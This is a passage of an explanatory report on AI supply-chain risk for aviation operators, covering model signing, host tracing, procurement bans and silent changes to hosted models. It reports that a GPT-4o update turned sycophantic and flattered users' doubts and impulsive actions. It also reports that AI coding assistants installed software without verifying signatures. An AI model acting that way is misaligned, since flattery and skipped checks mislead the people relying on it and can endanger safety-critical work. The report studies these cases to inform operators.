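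Probably the most common failure is not checking signatures at all. A team may switch verification off to fix an urgent fault and forget to switch it back on. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools can lead people to skip verification. AI assistants also skipped it in Shan's (2026) *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, which had them install research software in 1,920 trials. The assistants opened a signature or similar record in 9 trials and verified none, even where the wrong party had signed. Requiring approval for each command didn't change this. A vendor whose engineers install models with such assistants needs the software surrounding the assistant to check signatures.

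Kliukovkin proposes two settings for the software that downloads a model onto a server. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. In "warn" mode, the model starts and the system reports the problem. Kliukovkin accepts warn mode only for a limited period while an organisation introduces signatures, because an attacker who can alter the model can usually delete its signature too.

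Enforcing signature checks means that a fault in the checking system can block a good model. This is tolerable for the assistant, because mechanics can go back to the fault tree. The traffic detector should check the signature when a mechanic loads the file in the hangar, and keep the old version if the check fails. A check at each start-up that could disable the detector would need its own safety analysis, because a damaged certificate might remove the alerts from an otherwise working aircraft.

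### Signatures that last as long as the aircraft

A light aircraft can fly for 40 years, far longer than most signing arrangements last. On Maven Central, the median signer with a valid key had 1.37 years left before it expired. A signature can still be trusted after its certificate expires if the recipient has proof that it was made before the expiry date. The manufacturer can provide this proof by having an independent service add a signed time stamp, which the operator should store with the release.

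The algorithms may also fail. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the usual types today. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, calls this threat "harvest now, forge later" because an attacker could collect signed files and public keys today and forge signatures once such a computer exists. The attacker could then sign a new model for the traffic detector as if the manufacturer had released it. A 2024 draft from the US standards institute NIST would stop federal use of the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, when an aircraft delivered this year would be nine years old.

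NIST has standardised replacements. ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice. SLH-DSA depends only on the security of hash functions, and Campbell considers it suitable for long-lived archives. The new signatures are larger, at roughly 3,300 bytes for a common version of ML-DSA against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the difference is negligible compared with the size of a model file. Old equipment is harder to change. If the detector's loading software can check only elliptic-curve signatures, the manufacturer will have to replace that software on every aircraft, and may need approval for the change.

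Campbell recommends hybrid signatures in the meantime, in which each file carries one signature from an old algorithm and one from a new algorithm, and both must be valid. The proposal as a whole is untested, but hybrid signing is a cautious choice because a forger would have to break both algorithms. A manufacturer designing a detector now could include both checks and a way to add new algorithms and certificates later.

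Quantum computers are much less of a threat to SHA-256 hashes than to these signatures, so a hash in a protected approval record can still identify the approved file decades later. For existing releases, the manufacturer can check the old signatures on its archived manifests and sign the manifests again with a new algorithm. It has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that a valid old signature no longer proves who made it.

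## Tracing subcontractors and fourth-party hosts

A valid signature on the maintenance assistant's files shows which company released them, but not which companies handled a mechanic's question or whether those files were used to process it. To find out, the airline has to trace a request from one company to the next.

### The route of one request

Suppose a mechanic types a fault message into a vendor's web application. The application adds the system prompt and passes the text to a gateway, which forwards each request to one of several models or hosts. The gateway sends it to the cloud host, which picks a server in one of its regions, the areas where it groups its data centres. The base model and adapter run there, and their answer returns by the same route. The application also sends a copy of the question and answer to a monitoring tool run by another company, so that engineers can investigate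 complaints.

| Stop | Who runs it | Can it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | The vendor | Yes, through the system prompt and filters |
| Gateway | The vendor or a specialist company | Yes, by choosing another model or host |
| Model server | The cloud host | Yes, through the files, the precision and the serving software |
| Region | The host, within limits the vendor sets | Slightly, if the chips there differ |
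| Monitoring tool | Another software company | Only if it sits in the path and can block an answer |

The host runs the model itself because the weights are open. A proprietary model would add a model provider to the route, and that provider might rent its computers from another company. Some monitoring tools also use their own language model to grade answers. If anybody acts on the grades, the airline needs to list that model in its inventory.

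The route can differ from one question to the next without any change on the mechanic's screen. When a host is overloaded or down, a gateway can switch to a second one, which engineers call failover. Some gateways also choose whichever host is cheapest or fastest at that moment. The second host may have the base model but not the adapter, or the vendor may have configured the gateway to fall back on another company's general-purpose model.

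Vendors can usually control which hosts process their requests. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, lets customers list the hosts they accept and turn off fallbacks. Amazon's Bedrock service can process a request in a different region from the one that received it, but it records the processing region in the customer's log. The airline should therefore ask the vendor to list every permitted route, then test each one on its 500 past faults. It may be simpler to have the vendor allow only one route and show an error when that host fails.

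### How to trace it

1. Collect the list of subprocessors from the vendor, then from each company on that list.
2. Send sample questions and ask the vendor for the route each one took.
3. Compare the routes with network and billing records.
4. Repeat the exercise after each contract renewal.

A subprocessor is a company that handles personal data for another company that is itself handling the data for a customer. Many software companies publish lists of their subprocessors because EU data protection law entitles customers to know about changes. The lists need only include companies that handle personal data, so they may omit the base model's publisher, as well as the subcontractor that trained the adapter if the maintenance records had no names in them. A vendor with several products often has one list for all of them, so the airline can't tell which companies receive its questions.

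The airline should choose when to send the sample questions, without announcing the times. Including an invented fault code in each question makes it easy to find in the logs. The vendor's reply should include the request's identifier at every stop, the company, the region, the model's name and version, and the adapter's hash.

If the gateway diverts 3% of requests, a single question has a 97% chance of missing the diversion. With 100 questions the chance falls to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, but only if the diversions are independent of each other. In practice they cluster during outages, so the airline should spread its questions over several weeks, including nights and weekends.

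Billing records can show diversions that the samples miss. At 10,000 questions a year, mechanics would send about 830 in October. If the host's usage report for October shows 802, about 28 questions, a day's worth, probably went elsewhere. The comparison works only if the vendor tags usage by customer. Even then, a gateway that retries failed requests can inflate the count and hide the gap.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
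|---|---|---|
| Subprocessor list | Companies that may handle personal data for the vendor | Which of them took part in a given request |
| Vendor's log of a sample question | The companies, region and model name for that question | The route of other questions, or what the host did internally |
| Airline's network records | When its computers contacted the vendor | Anything beyond the vendor |
| Vendor's network records | Which company it contacted next | The content, which is encrypted, or any later stop |
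| Host's bills and usage reports | That the vendor used this host, and how much | Which version of the model ran |

The airline gets most of these records through the vendor, which could omit a host it didn't want to disclose from both the list and the log. But the vendor would then have to explain why the main host's usage was too low. Checking records against each other is therefore more useful than asking for one very detailed document.

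Renewals are a good time to repeat the tracing because vendors often change hosts when prices change. The vendor's renewal with its host matters as much as the airline's renewal with the vendor. The tracing is also worth repeating after an outage, since an engineer may have added an emergency route and forgotten to remove it.

### The Collins Aerospace outage

A trace can also reveal that several services depend on the same company. Late on 19 September 2025, a cyberattack hit MUSE, software from RTX's Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. ENISA confirmed that the cause was ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports that had to process passengers by hand. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of its 276 departures on the following Monday.

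The airport usually holds the contract for the software at a shared desk, so Collins was a fourth party to many of the airlines, as AOG Technics was to American Airlines. British Airways reportedly kept operating at Heathrow with a backup system.

The attack interrupted check-in but did not endanger aircraft in flight. AI services can have the same weakness. If the maintenance assistant, parts-planning program and document viewer come from three vendors that all rent from one host, a single attack could stop all three, or alter their answers without stopping them. An airline that records its routes in one table can sort the table by host and region to find such overlaps.

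The outage is also a reason to have failover, which conflicts with keeping to one approved route. A second host with the same files, tested in advance, would satisfy both aims but require a second set of tests. Where that is too expensive, the airline has to choose between the two aims. For the assistant, going without answers for an hour is probably safer than relying on an untested model.

### Supplier duties in aviation

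Wavestone's *Part-IS in 2026* reports that Part-IS, the EU's aviation information-security rules, has applied in full since 22 February 2026 and now covers maintenance organisations. It adds that EASA provides for an 18-month development phase after that date. The rules also require organisations to consider supply-chain and third-party risks where relevant, according to JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*.

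The assistant's vendor and host hold no aviation approval, so Part-IS doesn't bind them directly. Sassofia's *EASA Information Security Frequently Asked Questions Review June 2025* (2025) reproduces EASA's answer that the approved organisation should treat such companies as part of the "functional chain" whose risks it assesses, and that they have to meet the contractual requirements agreed with it.

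Part-IS also has a rule on contracted activities, point IS.I.OR.235, but it covers only outsourced information-security work, such as intrusion monitoring. The organisation has to oversee the contractor and make sure the authority can get access to the contractor. An airline that outsources fault diagnosis to an AI vendor has to rely mainly on the general risk assessment in point IS.I.OR.205, which includes interfaces with other organisations.

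A 2025 EASA decision amended the guidance for airlines, maintenance organisations, and design and production organisations such as the traffic detector's manufacturer. The version for design and production organisations, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), lists configuration management, the supply chain and contracted services among the matters to cover when treating each risk over the life of an asset.

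None of this explicitly requires an airline to know the name of its vendor's host, but an inspector could still ask how the airline assessed a chain it can't describe. Part-IS also concerns information security, so a vendor that changes hosts only to save money might argue that the regulation doesn't apply to the change.

AS9100, the aerospace industry's quality standard, deals more directly with changes of supplier. NASA adopted it in 2005, and its current revision, D, dates from 2016 (Plante, 2024, *Status of the Development of IA9100, Quality Management Systems*). Under clause 8.4.3, a certified company tells its suppliers which requirements they must meet. These can include passing applicable requirements, including the customer's, down to their own suppliers, and reporting changes of supplier or manufacturing location and getting approval for them.

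This wording suits the assistant well, because moving a model to another host or region looks much like moving production to another factory. The manufacturer of the traffic detector is likely to be certified, but an AI vendor from outside aerospace probably isn't, so the airline would have to copy the requirement into its contract with the vendor.

IA9100 will replace AS9100 and its European and Asian versions. It was still unpublished in August 2026. Lube (2026), in *What Aviation Suppliers Need to Know Now*, expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, with expanded requirements on information security and on managing suppliers and subcontractors. The Core Solution's *IA9100 Is Coming* predicts more attention to sub-tier suppliers, but this is a consultancy's expectation. Contracts written now should cite AS9100 Revision D.

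### A stricter model from finance

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. The register must also include the subcontractors that effectively underpin any service supporting a critical or important function.

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 adds rules for subcontracting such services. The contract must specify which parts the provider may subcontract and on what conditions. The provider must announce material changes early enough for the firm to assess them. The firm can object, and it can end the contract if the provider goes ahead anyway.

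| | Part-IS | AS9100 Revision D | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Approved aviation organisations | Companies certified to the standard | EU financial firms |
| Does the customer learn subcontractors' names? | Only if its contract requires it | Only if its contract requires it | Yes, where they underpin important functions |
| What happens when a subcontractor changes? | The contract decides | The supplier reports it and seeks approval, if the customer requires this | The firm gets notice, and can object and leave |

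The European Commission removed from the draft an article that would have required firms to monitor the whole subcontracting chain, saying that the Act gave no power to impose this requirement. An airline could still adopt the DORA approach for the uses it relies on, through contract terms that its vendor passes on to the companies below it in the chain. Vendors that also sell to European banks will already be familiar with the questions this approach involves.

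### The search for Claude in defence contracts

In 2026 US defence contractors had to trace Anthropic's Claude models through their supply chains within a few months. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon wanted a right to "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, the first time an American company had received such a designation.

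A Pentagon memo of 6 March ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported. A second memo in April moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of the products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

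The requests that contractors received varied widely. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes some with a single checkbox, worded so badly that a contractor could arguably tick either answer. Longer questionnaires asked whether any deliverable used Anthropic's technology, whether any subcontractor or sub-tier vendor did, and how long removal would take. Some main contractors wrote their own forms, which asked a subcontractor either to certify that an audit of its systems and its sub-tier vendors had found no Anthropic technology or to attach a plan for removing it by a fixed date.

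Many forms invoked the False Statements Act, so a careless answer could have legal consequences. If a contract contained the relevant clauses, the contractor also had to make reasonable inquiries and report any covered use within three business days. Breaking Defense points out that software companies subcontract to and partner with each other so often that users may not know an application relies on Anthropic.

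A vendor could honestly give a wrong answer about which models the maintenance assistant uses. If an aircraft manufacturer used the assistant on a defence contract, the vendor could say that it runs on an open-weight model, even though its gateway fell back on Claude during outages or its monitoring tool used Claude to grade answers. Only a trace would have revealed the use of Claude.

The scope of the ban was also unclear. It applies to use "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether this wording covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Mayer Brown advises contractors to sort their uses into direct contract work, business systems that support it and purely commercial activity, and to certify only what they have verified. The advice suits any company that must answer customers' questions about its AI suppliers.

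### The arguments in court

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got different results. On 27 August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). That act defines supply-chain risk more broadly.

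The government argues that a supplier able to restrict or alter a system the military depends on is a risk whatever its motives. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals majority accepted that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and held that the company's reason for doing so doesn't matter.

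Anthropic replied that Congress wrote the law to target hostile states and other bad actors, whereas Anthropic is an American company enforcing openly stated contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also read the statute as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes becomes a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection. According to National Law Review, the reasoning could extend to any provider that can cut off service for non-payment or push software updates.

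*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. In its ruling, the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. It also accepted a complete ban, partly because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Better records of where Claude ran might have made it easier to argue for a narrower measure, though nothing suggests they would have changed the result.

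The dispute continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and keep looking for direct and indirect uses.

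### Bans on named foreign models

Other US limits apply to models from particular foreign developers. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricts the use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its backer High-Flyer in Pentagon systems and by contractors on defence work.

A developer's name does not reliably show which companies trained a model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 model further and released the result as "R1 1776". DeepSeek also published smaller models that it built by further training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A contractor that searched its inventory for "DeepSeek" would miss R1 1776, and one that checked only the origin of the base weights could clear a Llama-based model that DeepSeek had trained.

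Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, is even harder to detect. The new model contains none of the old one's weights, so comparing weights would not show that they are related, and tests that compare their answers give only the probability that they are. Lawyers would have to decide whether a ban covers a distilled model, and they would need its training history to do so.

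A contractor should therefore ask for the parent of each model and adapter, and each earlier parent, back to the original training run. It should also ask whether any stage used another model's output as training data. The maintenance assistant's vendor could probably answer for the base model, but it would have to ask the subcontractor about the adapter. The subcontractor's staff might have used a public chatbot to tidy up old maintenance records without thinking of the chatbot as a source of training data.

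### Confidentiality and the need to know

Vendors have fair reasons to keep their suppliers' names private. An airline that knows who made the adapter could buy directly from that company. A public map of hosts and gateways would help attackers. The vendor may also have promised its subcontractor confidentiality.

These are good reasons not to publish the names, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement and is responsible for the safety of the work. The airline doesn't need prices, the subcontractor's training methods or the names of other customers. It has the strongest claim to the names of companies that can change the assistant's answers, which are the gateway, the host and the adapter's maker. For a monitoring tool that only receives copies, the type of service and the country may be enough for the safety case, though the airline's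 data protection staff will want the name.

If the vendor still refuses, an independent assessor could examine the routes under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they match the approved ones. This protects the vendor's secrets, but the airline can't tell whether two of its vendors share a host unless the same assessor examines both. If the vendor refuses this too, the airline can't say where the assistant's answers come from and should allow the assistant only as a verified use.

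## Why hosted models change without notice and why that matters

A trace shows which companies handled a mechanic's question on the day of the trace. A month later, the same companies may give different answers under the same model name, because the provider and host of a hosted model keep adjusting the service and sometimes change it by accident.

### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides these changes into model, system and surface layers. In the model layer, the provider may change the weights by training the model further, storing it at a lower precision, or replacing it with a smaller model trained to imitate it. The system layer covers the system prompt, the filters, the tokenizer, any documents or tools the model can use, the routing, and the amount of computing allowed per answer.

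The surface is the product through which people reach the model. A chat website and an API (the interface through which other software sends requests) can offer the same model name with different versions, prompts or filters. A host can also add its own components. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default, while OpenAI, the model's maker, has no such filter on its own API. An engineer who tries a model on the provider's chat site therefore learns little about how it will behave inside a vendor's product.

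Abraham and Bucknall point out that current AI rules mostly concern a model's weights, although many changes happen in the system around them. For an operator, the effect of a change matters more than where it happens. A new filter that blocks a question about fire extinguishers leaves the mechanic without an answer, even if the weights stay the same.

### How aliases and snapshots behave

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over nineteen months, it documented ten releases under that name in its release notes. These weren't silent updates in the strict sense, but a customer who didn't read the notes would have been just as surprised.

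Other providers' aliases work similarly. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and recommended specific versions for production use. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records another move of the "chat-latest" alias on 24 November. OpenAI says it will regularly update the model behind this name, and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production.

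A model's name may not show whether it refers to a fixed version or one that can change. OpenAI's changelog uses the word "snapshot" for chat-latest, although the model behind that name changes. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-1" was an alias for a dated version, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated names in the same style have been fixed since the Claude 4.6 generation. Abraham and Bucknall give "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias in one passage and describe that generation's names as immutable in another. An operator should look up the provider's definition and keep a dated copy of it.

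A snapshot solves the alias problem for the model layer. Anthropic promises that the model behind a fixed name stays the same for the lifetime of that name. The host can still change its filters, routing or serving software. The name's lifetime is also limited and can depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

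The best-known study of changing models, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, mostly compares dated snapshots. It found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes this as a fall "without any version change", but the study compared two separately dated versions, and customers could choose the older one. OpenAI explained that year, as quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, that most measures had improved but some tasks might get worse, so it let customers pin a version.

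Those models are no longer current, but the result is still a good reason to test each new snapshot. One likely cause of the fall was formatting, since the June version put marks around its code that stopped the code from running. A similar change could break software that copies part numbers from the maintenance assistant's answers into an order form.

### Faults that the provider didn't know about

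In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

The first fault sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated among some users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

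The second fault was a wrong setting on some of the chips. It occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code.

The third fault was harder to see. Some steps in ranking the possible next words used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different words first, and the most likely word sometimes disappeared. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The same question could succeed once and fail the next time. In the maintenance assistant, a fault like this could remove "valve" from consideration and send the mechanic to the sensor.

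Customers' exposure depended on their host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the second fault affected neither. The account gives no evidence that pinning a snapshot protected customers, since the faults were in the systems that served the model.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted requests.

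If the maintenance assistant had run on Sonnet 4 and received 10,000 questions a year, mechanics would have asked it about 660 questions between 5 and 28 August, and about five would have gone to the wrong servers. An airline would be unlikely to notice five slightly worse answers. A gateway with failover wouldn't have switched to another host either. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, from the practitioner's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that a gateway logs a valid but worse answer as a success.

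A similar fault affected Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change, released on 26 March, that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

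Chishti and colleagues may have observed a smaller case. In their trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. The evidence is weak because they used the web interface, which didn't show an exact version, and ran each prompt only three to five times. Some of their other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain the result.

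A supplier can't send a change notice for a fault it hasn't found, so an operator needs some way to check the service directly, however good its contract is.

### Changes that providers chose to make

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic: it tried to please users, for example by validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version. In less than a week, people using GPT-4o had the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again, all under the same name.

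OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

A sycophantic maintenance assistant would be a hazard. If a mechanic types "I think it's the pump again" but the symptoms suggest another cause, the assistant needs to suggest that cause. Test questions that contain only fault messages wouldn't reveal sycophancy, because they don't include an opinion for the model to agree with.

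Two of the 2026 changes to Claude Code were also deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. It explained the change to users in the program, and reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and it removed the line on 20 April. None of this affected the API, so a customer that tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong while people using the product complained.

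Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had planned to limit the model's usefulness for developing competing AI models, without showing users when it did so. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods Anthropic could use, which were modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that produces adapters. A provider can therefore apply an adapter to some requests without changing the model's name.

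*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and that the company dropped the covert limits by 10 June. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology and its new arrangement, under which flagged requests visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8. The policy was never aimed at anything like aircraft maintenance, but it matters to an operator because it shows that a provider can limit a model without customers seeing it.

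Two days later, Anthropic withdrew the model. A US export-control order barring access by foreign nationals had reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 for everybody. Moving to a cloud host didn't help, because Amazon also withdrew the model from Bedrock, Tech Trenches reports.

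Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a small model that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the bypass that had worried the government, but that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic notifies users and sends the flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The name and underlying model had not changed since June, but a test from June would no longer predict how those requests were handled. Anthropic has kept adjusting the safeguards since the model's return.

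OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *Cyber Safety* explains that OpenAI sends traffic with signs of risky hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that it sometimes flags legitimate work. At first, OpenAI applied some of these checks to whole accounts. If a vendor used one account for all its customers, one customer's security research could presumably have changed the model that answered the others. The API's logs include the responding model's name, so the vendor should store it with each answer.

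### Whether providers' reasons are good ones

A provider that learns of a way to bypass its safeguards can't wait three months for every customer to repeat its tests, and describing the fix in detail beforehand could help attackers. OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o was also a sudden change, and a longer notice period would have kept the sycophantic version in service longer. Keeping every old configuration running for every customer would also be expensive, and most customers prefer a faster or cheaper service to one that never changes.

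These are good reasons for short notice, but not for saying nothing afterwards. Anthropic showed with the Fable 5 classifier that a provider can add a safeguard quickly and still tell the user when another model answers. The weakest reason is that a change is subtle, because the provider doesn't know which small changes matter to an airline. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion after the GPT-4o update and promised to announce even subtle changes.

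The law can also force a provider to withdraw a model. No supplier could have warned its customers of the June order, so an operator that can't do without a service shouldn't depend on a model that one company can switch off.

### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the fullest comparison of providers' disclosure. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics such as versions, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

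| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented version that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list showing which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
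| A way to link the model being served to its published evaluation | 0 |

Every provider puts a version in its model names (first row), but only five document that customers can keep using a specific version (fourth row). Changelogs record new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that four providers document changes in behaviour and in another that three do.

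GPT-5 shows why the last row is zero. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on it uses the names "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so a reader can't tell which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest, stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7, though some reported figures were the highest scores from several internal versions. Even then, a customer must trust the provider that the API is running that snapshot with the same prompt and filters.

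The seven hosts answered four further questions, and six met three of the four criteria. The most important criterion for the maintenance assistant is numerical precision, which only Together AI disclosed for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't publish. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest arrangement they found. An outsider still has to trust the hash that Replicate's systems report, but the example weakens any argument that fixed, identifiable deployments are impractical.

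Only one person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the evidence behind each score. The average also mixes two scales because two providers had a maximum of 35 points, but this makes little difference, since averaging the nine percentages instead gives 45.0%. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and couldn't use some of Meta's service. Providers have also released new models since. A low score means that outsiders can't verify something. The provider may have excellent internal records and might show them to a customer that asked.

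That last possibility matters to an airline, which can negotiate for information that a researcher can't get. But the provider's terms of use may prevent the airline from checking. Six of the nine providers, including Cohere, which had the second-highest score, restrict benchmarking either directly or through broad bans on competing uses.

### What this means for the two examples

The traffic detector runs from a frozen file, so changes like these cannot happen in service. But a known flaw also stays until the manufacturer releases a correction and mechanics have installed it across the fleet.

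Hosted models can still affect the detector before delivery. Suppose the manufacturer used a hosted model under an alias to label 200,000 training images over three months, and the provider pointed the alias to a new version in the sixth week. The new version might stop labelling gliders that are partly hidden by cloud. The detector would then learn from inconsistent labels, and freezing its weights would preserve the effects. The manufacturer should label the images with a snapshot, record the model version with each label, and relabel a sample of early images at the end.

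The maintenance assistant can change without notice in more places. The publisher can't alter the host's existing copy of the base model, but the vendor, the subcontractor and the host can change the parts around it. To the airline, the product name on the mechanics' screen works as an alias even if the vendor has pinned every part behind it, because the vendor can later pin different versions.

A word limit like the one in Claude Code could also make the assistant stop citing the manual, and the vendor's own accuracy score might not fall.

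### Choosing a form of supply

These incidents suggest which form of supply suits each level of use in the operator's inventory. The table is a working judgement and doesn't come from an aviation rule.

| Level of use | Suitable form of supply | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Certified equipment | Frozen file on board | The installed file matches the approved hash |
| Relied-on use | Model the operator runs itself | The operator controls changes to its own servers |
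| Relied-on use, if the operator can't run the model | Hosted snapshot | The vendor and host also fix the prompt, filters, precision and route, and the operator tests the service regularly |
| Verified use | Hosted snapshot | The verification really is full and independent |
| Record only | Hosted alias | The use hasn't grown into something safety-relevant |

Running the traffic detector on board is the clear choice, because a light aircraft can't depend on a network connection to detect other aircraft, and the manufacturer has to show that the detector in service is the one it tested.

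Relied-on uses are harder. An airline that runs the model itself controls every layer and is protected from a sudden withdrawal. But it then has to find its own faults, install its own security fixes and stop its IT department from updating a driver without telling anyone. Anthropic, with far more engineers and its own testing teams, took weeks to find three faults in its own infrastructure. An airline with two part-time administrators might do worse running a model itself than using a careful host, although it could keep the whole system unchanged, which a host with many customers usually won't do.

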